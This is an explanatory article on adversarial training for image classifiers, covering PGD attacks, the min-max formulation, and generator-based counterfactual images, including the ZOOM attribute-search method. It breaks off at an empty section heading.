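# Adversarial training on generated counterfactual images

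## Adversarial training as a contest between attacker and classifier

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. An algorithm searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, the model trains on those inputs with their correct labels, and the search starts again on the updated model. In the standard version, the search adds faint noise to the pixels of a photograph. A more recent version runs the search through a generative model, a program that makes images, to produce realistic pictures, such as the same face with different hair or the same bird against another background. Such a picture is a counterfactual image if the edit changes the classifier's prediction but not the correct label. Researchers first worked out the theory for pixel noise, and the version with generated images uses nearly all of it.

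### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of these numbers. The classifier combines them with its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function measures how bad the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training computes the gradient of the average loss, the list of slopes that give how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and lowers the loss by moving each weight a small amount against its slope.

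With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. An adversarial example is an input altered this way until the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change.

A very simple classifier might separate cats from dogs by multiplying each of 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight, adding the results into a score $s$, and reporting $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of "cat". In this example, the weights have an average size of 0.04, some positive and some negative, and a certain cat photograph scores 2, so the probability of "cat" is 88% and the loss is 0.13. An attacker then darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by roughly 0.00125, and all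 3,072 together lower it by 3.86. The probability of "cat" drops to 14% and the loss rises to 2.0. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by about 0.07, because most of its effects cancel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to many small pixel changes adding up. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same in larger images, but the combined effect grows with the number of pixels. Their linear classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% errors to 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of the range. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer one of the competing explanations in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They measured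 the set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class and found that it extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of that class. On their account, almost any image is close to one that the network would confidently assign to almost any class.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on images as they come. Nothing in that goal refers to an attacker, so, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, remark, the fragility should not come as a surprise. The remedy of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, was to write the attacker into the goal:

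$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The classifier $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the pixels, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, and $L$ is the loss on the altered image. The inner maximisation, $\max$, searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimisation, $\min$, adjusts the weights to reduce the average.

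Most work defines $\mathcal{S}$ by limiting a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its standard limit $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker under an $\ell_2$ limit may alter a few pixels a lot.

*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry's online tutorial, points out that the attacker moves second and knows the weights exactly, because the $\max$ is inside the $\min$. If the classifier's loss is still tiny, no allowed change can fool it, whatever the attack method.

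*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* describes the procedure as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This description is exact for the training loss but only approximate for classification errors, which are what users care about. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 95% to 60%, the cross-entropy rises tenfold, but the classifier still chooses the correct class. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to the zero-sum formulation because an attacker who raises the loss is not guaranteed to cause more errors.

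### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every allowed change, so the inner maximisation needs an approximate method. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending its negative. For one image, it runs as follows.

1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the altered image. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
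3. Project: bring any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that began at 100 and started the search at 105 might go to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Without the random start, according to the tutorial, training can produce a classifier whose loss is steep near the starting points but nearly flat at them, so the gradient at those points no longer leads to nearby images with high loss.

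PGD may stop at a local peak, where the loss is higher than at nearby inputs but lower than at some input farther away. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their search could still have missed an isolated, much higher peak.

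Each training step takes a batch of labelled images and runs PGD on each image against the current weights. It then computes the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and moves the weights slightly against the gradient of that loss. Because the weights have changed, PGD produces new attacks for the next batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with the common ten-step search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

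A comparison by Mądry and colleagues shows how much of the benefit depends on the quality of the search. They trained one large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: on ordinary images, on images from the fast gradient sign method, and on images from PGD. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, requires little computation and takes a single signed step of size $\varepsilon$. The table gives the accuracy of each training run.

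| Training images | Unaltered test images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The one-step search produced such a narrow range of images that the network overfitted to them and had no resistance to stronger attacks. Training with PGD did make the network resistant, but it lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) by eight points. Random noise is a poor substitute for either search. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks for handwritten digits on randomly perturbed images, the one-step attack still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test images, while adversarial training reduced the error rate to 18%.

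The best result on CIFAR-10 has improved considerably since 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, after training on 300 million generated images. The generator only supplied more training images, and the attack was still pixel noise. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

### Why the gradient at the worst case is the one to follow

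The training step seems to skip something. The worst change $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, so when the weights move, $\delta^*$ moves too, yet the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut. If $\delta^*$ is the only maximiser, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) = \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)$$

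Suppose an attacker has only two options, with losses of 3.0 and 2.5. A small enough change to the weights alters both losses slightly but leaves the first one larger, so the maximum loss changes exactly as the first loss does. With a continuous range of options, the attacker's best option can shift slightly as the weights change. This shift doesn't affect the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights, because either the loss is flat around the best option or the limit on the attacker's changes holds that option in place.

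The theorem needs a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, a closed and bounded set of changes, and the exact maximum of the loss over that set. Neural networks have kinks where the loss is not smooth, but Mądry and colleagues reply that training almost never lands on one. The bigger concern is that PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which that maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss on the attack that PGD found, but this does not guarantee a lower loss on worse attacks outside the region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cautions that a search that stops well short of the maximum can give a misleading direction for updating the weights.

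Even when the search finds an exact maximum, following the gradient there can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem. The loss could rise this way when two different changes are equally damaging, because an update that fixes one may make the other worse. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction and saw faster early gains with it, but plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two common components, and they had no theory to explain why. The case for following the PGD gradient is therefore mostly empirical. According to the tutorial, the better the search is in practice, the closer training comes to behaving as the theorem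 predicts.

### What a norm limit buys, and what it leaves out

A norm limit defines exactly which changes the attacker may make to an image. Robust accuracy at 8/255, for instance, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within that limit. Anyone can test a reported figure with a new attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

The limit also usually keeps the original label correct. Training needs a label for each altered image, and because no person supplies one, the algorithm copies the label of the original. This is mostly safe for a cat whose pixels have changed by 3%. But in a small test with human judges, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, even at this limit. They concluded that attacks should produce only images that still match their labels. This condition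 is much harder to meet without the limit.

There is good reason to remove the limit on how much each pixel can change. A change of 3% per pixel cannot relight a room, turn a head, restyle someone's hair or put a bird over water instead of forest. Each of these edits changes many pixels by a large amount without changing the correct label. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) starts from this objection. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which merely shifting hue and saturation, with brightness preserved, pushed accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. The tutorial warns against expecting a model to resist a kind of attack that it never trained on. It adds that the set of changes people care about, all the images a human would regard as reasonably the same, is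 extremely hard to characterise. No formula for that set exists, but a model that has learned to make realistic images offers a rough substitute.

### Generators and CLIP

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train together. The generator turns a latent code, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and its output provides the gradient used to improve the generator. Only the generator is needed after training. Small changes to the code usually produce small changes in the image, and gradients pass through the generator, so a search like PGD can adjust the code instead of the pixels. Mądry and colleagues warn in their lecture notes against confusing GANs with adversarial training because both names use the word "adversarial". In adversarial training, the attacker is a search procedure with no weights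 to train.

StyleGAN is a GAN with layered latent codes. Gowal and colleagues describe it as working in two stages. The first converts a random code into an intermediate code that better separates different kinds of variation. The second builds the image from the intermediate code, with different parts of the code acting at different resolutions. For faces, the coarse layers control features such as pose, and the fine layers mainly control the colour scheme. Combining the coarse layers of one face with the fine layers of another gives roughly the first face in the second one's colours.

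Diffusion models make images by removing noise. In training, the network receives real images with varying amounts of random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, often guided by a text prompt. A search can therefore alter the starting noise or the prompt. More steps tend to give better images but increase the computation needed to take a gradient through the whole process. Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. For one generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used, it was 35.5 with five steps and 1.8 with twenty.

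CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. Training on images with their captions pulls matching pairs together, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a picture fits a description. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. The same score can be used to check whether a generated image shows what it should, but CLIP has adversarial examples too. Salvatore and colleagues report that natural images score only about 0.3 against a vague prompt like "an image of a cat", while white noise scores 0.25. Their gradient search started from random pixels and raised the score above 0.6, even when the prompt was gibberish.

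## What a counterfactual image is, and the argument for training on it

A search through a generator has no pixel limit to protect the label, so the definition of a counterfactual image has to mention the label itself. Write $f(x)$ for the class that a classifier assigns to an image $x$, and $o(x)$ for the true class. A realistic edited image $\hat{x}$ is a counterfactual image of $x$ if

$$o(\hat{x}) = o(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x}) \neq f(x)$$

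The term "counterfactual image" here follows *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which looks for edits that change the prediction "while fixing the ground truth". Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cow on grass. An edited version that puts the same cow on a beach is a counterfactual image only if the classifier now labels it as something else, such as a camel.

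Whether an image is counterfactual therefore depends on the classifier. One network may misclassify the cow on the beach while another gets it right, and the first may also get it right after more training. The definition also doesn't require the original prediction to be correct. If a two-class classifier gets the original image wrong, any edit that flips its prediction makes the prediction correct, so a search for mistakes should start from images that the classifier gets right.

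### Four neighbouring ideas

Several other kinds of image have similar names or similar uses.

| Kind of image | True label | Prediction | Does the classifier guide the choice of image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual image | Same as the original's | Changes | Yes |
| Class-changing counterfactual | Changes to a target class | Changes to the target class | Yes |
| Causal counterfactual | Fixed by the designer's rule, such as "the shape decides" | Anything | No |
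| Unrestricted adversarial example | Anything; no original needed | Wrong | Usually |
| Random augmentation | Presumably the same | Anything | No |

Class-changing counterfactuals come from research on explaining decisions by describing what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) gives the example of a bank's software refusing a loan. An explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. Approving the richer applicant would not be a mistake by the software. The equivalent for images is changing a handwritten 3 into a 9 in the same handwriting.

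People confuse the two ideas because one optimisation problem can produce both:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The first term measures how far the new image is from the original, the second measures how far the prediction is from the desired class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term uses the true label. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in whether people can interpret the change. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two coincide, and bound how much their results can differ.

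Freiesleben answers with a thought experiment about a classifier that is right about every image that has a true label. Solving the problem above still yields the 9 nearest to a given 3, which is a good explanation, but no adversarial example exists because nothing fools this classifier. So counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ, even though one algorithm can find both. Counterfactual images, as defined here, count as adversarial examples under this distinction.

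A causal counterfactual changes one factor in the process that produces an image and leaves the others alone. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator out of three networks. One draws a mask $m$ in the shape of an object, another makes a texture $t$, and the third makes a background $b$. A fixed formula combines them:

$$x = m \odot t + (1-m) \odot b$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the texture shows inside the mask and the background outside it. During training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all three networks receive the same class label and learn to reproduce the output of an ordinary GAN. Afterwards each can receive a different label, which allows a billion combinations, such as a pirate ship with the texture of a banana. Sauer and Geiger then trained classifiers on real and generated images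 together. For each generated image, a classifier had to predict the label given to one network, such as the shape network, while the other labels varied at random.

Their clearest result concerns handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit during training but was random at test time. Ordinary training reached 35.9% accuracy. Adding images from a standard GAN, which reproduces the link between colour and digit, gave 40.7%, and adding counterfactual images instead gave 95.1%. The gains on photographs were much smaller. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with altered backgrounds, the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds narrowed from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but mostly because accuracy on matching backgrounds fell. Accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

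The classifier's weights play no part in choosing the images, so this method involves no search. The designer also has to know the causal structure in advance. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their split into object and background does not work for scenes with several objects or for many medical images. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) argues that the design does not extend to cases where the number of factors is unknown. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), adds that the method can be computationally demanding. Computation seems the lesser problem, since Sauer and Geiger started from pretrained networks and finished within 12 hours on one graphics card.

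Counterfactual images are most similar to unrestricted adversarial examples. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define these as all legitimate images for which $f(x) \neq o(x)$. They include norm-bounded attacks and any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. A counterfactual image also has an original that differs from it in a known way. If the hair was changed, then the hair, or something that changed along with it, caused the error.

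Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, draw a similar distinction. Under their "content-preserving" rule, an attacker receives an image of a particular person and may change anything as long as it clearly remains that person. Under their "content-constrained" rule, the attacker may use any picture of a cat, for example. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, generate adversarial images from a text instruction, with no original image. To test whether such an image still fits the instruction, they make the generator produce a similar second image, which in effect serves as the original, and count only pairs in which the classifier gets the second image right.

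Random augmentation flips, crops or recolours training images and keeps their labels. The edits don't depend on the classifier, so many of them produce images that it already classifies correctly. Random augmentation differs from adversarial search in degree, since making 100 random edits of an image and training on the one with the highest loss is already a crude inner maximisation.

### Is the true label really unchanged?

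Luo and colleagues found that shortening a person's hair made an age classifier more likely to classify the person as older. StyleGAN generated these faces, so they have no real age, and the label is "perceived age", either young or senior. A haircut wouldn't change a label based on a real person's date of birth, but it can change how old a face looks. Most faces look clearly young or senior whatever their hair. However, a haircut might move a borderline face from one label to the other, and then the classifier would be right to change its answer.

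Lipstick is a harder case. It is one of the edits Luo and colleagues make to faces, and perceived gender is one of the labels they study. If the label records how viewers perceive a person, adding lipstick can change the correct label, because viewers use it as evidence. If the label records the person's own gender, lipstick doesn't change it, but no picture can establish the correct label, especially when the person shown doesn't exist. A developer may still want the classifier to give the same answer with and without lipstick, but that is a decision about how the classifier should behave and needs its own justification.

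Luo and colleagues found their cat/dog classifier especially sensitive to vertical pupils, a cat trait that is rare in photographs of dogs. A dog edited to have them is still a dog to almost any viewer, because it keeps a dog's muzzle, ears and coat. The label becomes less clear when a search adds more edits, and Luo and colleagues also combined changes to eye shape, nose colour and fur pattern. Enough such changes would turn the dog into a cat, and at some point in between, viewers would not agree on the species. Freiesleben allows for inputs with no true label, either because expert judges disagree or because the input is unrealistic. On that view the in-between animal is not a counterfactual image, since $o(\hat{x})$ has no value.

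All three cases depend on who decides the correct label. Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority vote as the true label, including for the gender of faces. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a stricter rule for a contest in which attackers try to fool classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. An attack counts only if every human judge agrees that the image is obviously one or the other. If each of five judges independently has an 80% chance of giving the original label, the image keeps that label 94% of the time under majority voting but only 33% of the time under unanimity.

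Hu and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by using coarser classes. They count a success only when the classifier gets the broader category wrong, so mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark doesn't count. Luo and colleagues asked 34 people whether the label was still correct, and agreement ranged from 88% to 94%.

A reasonable standard is that the true label is whatever people would call the edited image on its own, using the label's stated definition. Images on which people disagree are excluded. This settles the slit-pupilled dog and most of the haircuts, but someone has to define the label before it can settle the lipstick case.

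### Why explanations work better on robust classifiers

The classifier partly determines whether a search merely fools it or really changes the image's class. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) searched within an $\ell_2$ limit for the image that gives the highest confidence in a chosen class. With an ordinary network, confidence rises almost immediately and the image gains only fine-grained noise. With an adversarially trained network, confidence tends to rise only after recognisable features of the new class have appeared. They point out that if the limit is large enough, attacks on a robust network are no longer adversarial, because the true class has changed or become ambiguous. They concluded that robustness is necessary for visual explanations made by changing pixels directly.

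A generator can make up for a classifier that lacks robustness. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, did not change the classifier's weights but put a diffusion model in front of it. At each step of the attack, the diffusion model adds a little noise to the image and then removes it, which erases the fine patterns that an attack normally relies on. PGD then has to change visible features, such as a smile, even when the classifier was not trained to be robust.

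Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, tested both kinds of classifier with one method. Their generator learns to move an image gradually from one class to another, such as from deer to horse, and a term in its training loss rewards it when the classifier predicts the target class. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, all the generated images received the target label, and their Fréchet Inception Distance from real images of that class was 62.5. With an adversarially trained classifier, only 83.5% received the target label, but the distance fell to 55.7, so the images resembled the target class more closely. Sevellec and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier leaves fewer shortcuts to exploit, so an image has to change substantially before the prediction does.

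The two classifiers also differed in design and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. But lower accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. When Sevellec and colleagues degraded the ordinary classifier to 86.3% accuracy, close to the robust one's 87.5%, all the images still received the target label and the distance was 64.0. Meaningful explanations therefore no longer require a robust classifier, but using one still seems to make them more realistic.

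Robustness helps explanation but could cause trouble for counterfactual training. As a classifier becomes more robust, the easiest remaining way to change its prediction may be to change what the picture shows. The search could then drift from counterfactual images to class-changing ones, while the training loop keeps attaching the old labels.

### The argument in five premises

The case for counterfactual training rests on five premises:

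1. Failures in use come largely from meaningful variation, not from tiny noise.
2. A generator can produce that variation.
3. The edits keep the true label.
4. A search finds failures that random generation misses.
5. The repairs carry over to images that the generator did not make.

If the third premise is false, training teaches the classifier mistakes. If only the fourth is false, generated images are still worth training on, but the search wastes computation. If the fifth is false, the classifier has learned to handle only one generator's images.

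Gilmer and colleagues make the best case for the first premise. In 2018 they looked for a real product or service that an attacker would have to fool with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. People who stream boxing matches illegally get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Failures also happen without an attacker. Sauer and Geiger describe a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them, and so fails when a cow stands somewhere else. These examples show that tiny noise is a poor model of the danger, but not that edits to hair, fur or scenery are a good one, since no classifier can recognise a stop sign that is lying face down on the road.

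As for the second premise, generators offer control over much of what varies between photographs. StyleGAN can change pose separately from colour, and text prompts let a user name an attribute that no dataset has labelled. But a generator also learns from a dataset, so it may have the same gaps as the classifier and be unable to depict the failures that matter most. Sauer and Geiger note that a standard generative model cannot draw a green zero if every zero in its training data was red. Luo and colleagues report that their version of StyleGAN works poorly on images unlike its training data, and that they have to assume CLIP is unbiased and covers every relevant attribute.

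The third premise is plausible whenever the edited attribute has nothing to do with the class. A cow moved to a beach is still a cow. But the search favors edits that raise the loss, and turning the cow into a camel would raise it too. A pixel limit of 3% mostly prevents such changes. Without that limit, the method needs another safeguard, which will sometimes fail.

The fourth premise is that a search can find rare failures that random generation would seldom produce. Suppose a classifier fails only when ten attributes, each equally likely to be present or absent, all take particular values. Random generation would produce that combination about once in 1,024 images, whereas a search can use the gradient to adjust all ten attributes together. A search that uses the classifier's weights also changes as training updates them. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack that ignores the weights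 amounts to a fixed distribution of images, which a defender can sample and train on. The advantage of searching disappears if failures are common, because random generation then finds plenty of them with less computation. This happened with Sauer and Geiger's coloured digits, where accuracy rose from 36% to 95% without any search.

The fifth premise rests on the hope that a classifier which has seen many faces with altered hair stops relying on hair, in photographs as well as in generated images. But it could instead learn to recognise the generator's output and treat it separately. Sauer and Geiger attribute part of their remaining background gap to the difference between generated and real images. Work on pixel noise is also discouraging, since Brown and colleagues point out that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against small rotations. Even if the training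 does carry over to photographs, it can reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. Grass makes a cow more likely in most photographs, so a classifier that ignores it loses a useful clue.

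## Searching for failures along named attributes

The most direct way to specify what a search for realistic failures may change is to list attributes in ordinary words. Luo and colleagues built a system called ZOOM in which the user types words such as "bangs" or "pale skin". The search then adjusts the amount of each attribute until a classifier changes its prediction. This requires adjusting only one number per attribute, rather than the thousands of pixel values that PGD adjusts.

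ZOOM combines pretrained StyleGAN and CLIP models with the classifier under test, and the search does not change the weights of any of the three. Most of the classifiers were trained on CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "young" and "smiling".

### From a word to an edit

CLIP's vector for "a face with eyeglasses" mostly describes a face, so ZOOM subtracts the neutral part:

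$$\Delta t = \mathrm{CLIP}(\text{"a face with eyeglasses"}) - \mathrm{CLIP}(\text{"a face"})$$

StyleGAN cannot use this difference directly. It draws an image from a style vector $s$, a long list of numbers, or channels, that control features at its various layers. To link the two, ZOOM borrows a technique from an earlier image editor, StyleCLIP. The technique changes one channel at a time, generates the altered images, and records how CLIP's vector for the image moves. These records form a matrix $M$, and the product $M\Delta t$ estimates how relevant each channel is to eyeglasses. Channels that fall below a threshold $\lambda$ drop out:

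$$\Delta s = (M\Delta t)\odot \mathbb{1}\big(M\Delta t > \lambda\big)$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. If three channels had relevances of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.18 and the threshold were 0.1, the direction for eyeglasses would be (0.30, 0, 0.18).

ZOOM repeats this for each of the user's $N$ attributes, scales every direction to length 1, and adds them up with weights $w_i$:

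$$\hat{x} = G\Big(s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\lVert \Delta s_i\rVert}\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator. With this scaling, a weight of 10 is the same distance along every direction. A negative weight removes an attribute instead of adding it. Because the edits are additive, a user can introduce a new attribute without retraining anything.

### What each part of the loss prevents

The search starts from a random generated face and lowers a weighted sum of three terms:

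$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{struct}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first is the flip loss, the cross-entropy between the prediction for the edited face and the opposite of the original prediction. Suppose an age classifier gives a face a 90% probability of being young, so the target is 10%. The flip loss starts at 2.08 and falls to 0.33 when the prediction reaches 10%. If the edit lowers the prediction further, to 1%, the loss rises to 0.47, so overshooting the target doesn't help the search.

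The structural term uses a standard score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), to compare the brightness, contrast and layout of the two images. It discourages edits that change the background or distort the face. The attribute term uses CLIP to classify both images and penalises any difference in the label under test. Without this term, the easiest way to make an eyeglasses classifier output "no eyeglasses" would be to remove the eyeglasses.

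Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) test the effect of removing such terms in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*. Their loss has counterparts of all three and adds a penalty on the size of the edit. They tested it on a gender classifier deliberately trained to rely on smiles. With the full loss, the search changed the classifier's prediction from "male" to "female" by editing the smile, without altering the person's apparent gender. Without the flip loss, the image hardly changed, and without the CLIP term, the search altered the apparent gender itself. Removing the structural term changed the contrast, and removing the size penalty led to needless edits around the eyes. These are examples from individual faces, not measured rates, but they are consistent with each term's purpose.

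ZOOM lowers the loss by gradient steps on the weights alone:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{clamp}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(w - \eta\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The clamp sets any weight outside the range to the nearest endpoint, because exaggerated edits badly distort the generated image. In one set of tests, $\eta$ was 0.2 and $\epsilon$ was 30. The clamp has the same role as the projection in PGD, but it limits the strength of an attribute rather than the change to a pixel.

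The most damaging edit is not necessarily the largest one the clamp allows. Luo and colleagues explain that an attribute's direction need not match the direction to which the classifier responds, but this cannot fully account for the result. If the classifier's score changed linearly along the attribute's direction, the worst point would still be at one end of the range, just as the attack on the linear cat classifier moved every pixel to its limit. The score must therefore also change nonlinearly. For instance, a short fringe might push an age classifier towards "young", while a very long one hides the eyes and has some other effect. The loss also contributes because the structural and CLIP terms penalise large edits and the flip loss rises again after overshooting.

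Luo and colleagues also tried PGD's signed steps. These flipped 50% of an age classifier's predictions, compared with 67% for ordinary gradient steps. For a mustache classifier, the figures were 25% and 36%. Signed steps all have the same length, so the weights can only land on a grid, and the search often bounced around a minimum without reaching it. But the signed search kept the images much closer to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.81 compared with 0.57 for the age classifier, where 1 means identical. Some of the extra flips from ordinary steps therefore probably came from larger edits rather than a better search.

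### How much depends on the list

The flip rate is the share of edited images that change the classifier's prediction. Luo and colleagues measured it for two classifiers as they lengthened the list of attributes.

| Attributes available to the search | Perceived age | Big lips |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin, pointy nose | 61.95% | 83.47% |
| The same, plus beard | 72.08% | 90.07% |
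| The same, plus smiling | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| The same, plus lipstick | 90.96% | 94.07% |
| All eight attributes, with 200 search steps | 92.91% | 94.87% |

With five attributes, the search found no failure of the age classifier on 38% of faces. Adding three more attributes reduced that to 9%. A classifier that looks fairly robust may therefore only have been tested on the wrong attributes, so whoever chooses them needs to know the subject well.

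Adding lipstick to the list of attributes lowered the flip rate for big lips by about two points. An ideal search could set the new weight to zero, so adding an attribute should never raise its total loss. The drop suggests that the extra dimension made the search harder, and running more steps recovered part of the drop. Some of the flips from adding a beard may be correct answers, as with haircuts.

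### Reading the failure

The advantage over pixel noise is that a person can see what went wrong and name it. To rank attributes, ZOOM runs a separate search along each one and averages the change in the classifier's probability:

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\big|$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the most damaging version of image $x$ when only attribute $i$ may change. A developer can use the ranking to decide which photographs to collect. For an eyeglasses classifier, bushy eyebrows were the most influential attribute on the list, perhaps because they sit where the frames would be.

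A ranking like this is hard to check because nobody knows a classifier's true weaknesses in advance. Luo and colleagues therefore gave an age classifier a known weakness by training it on 10,000 young faces with bangs, 10,000 older faces without, and only 100 each of young faces without bangs and older faces with them. ZOOM correctly ranked bangs first. A similar search using AttGAN, a face editor that learned its attributes from human labels, also ranked bangs first but found less sensitivity to the other attributes. Luo and colleagues suspect that AttGAN separates attributes better. If so, some of the sensitivity that ZOOM reports for other attributes may be sensitivity to bangs.

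### Moving attributes and pixels together

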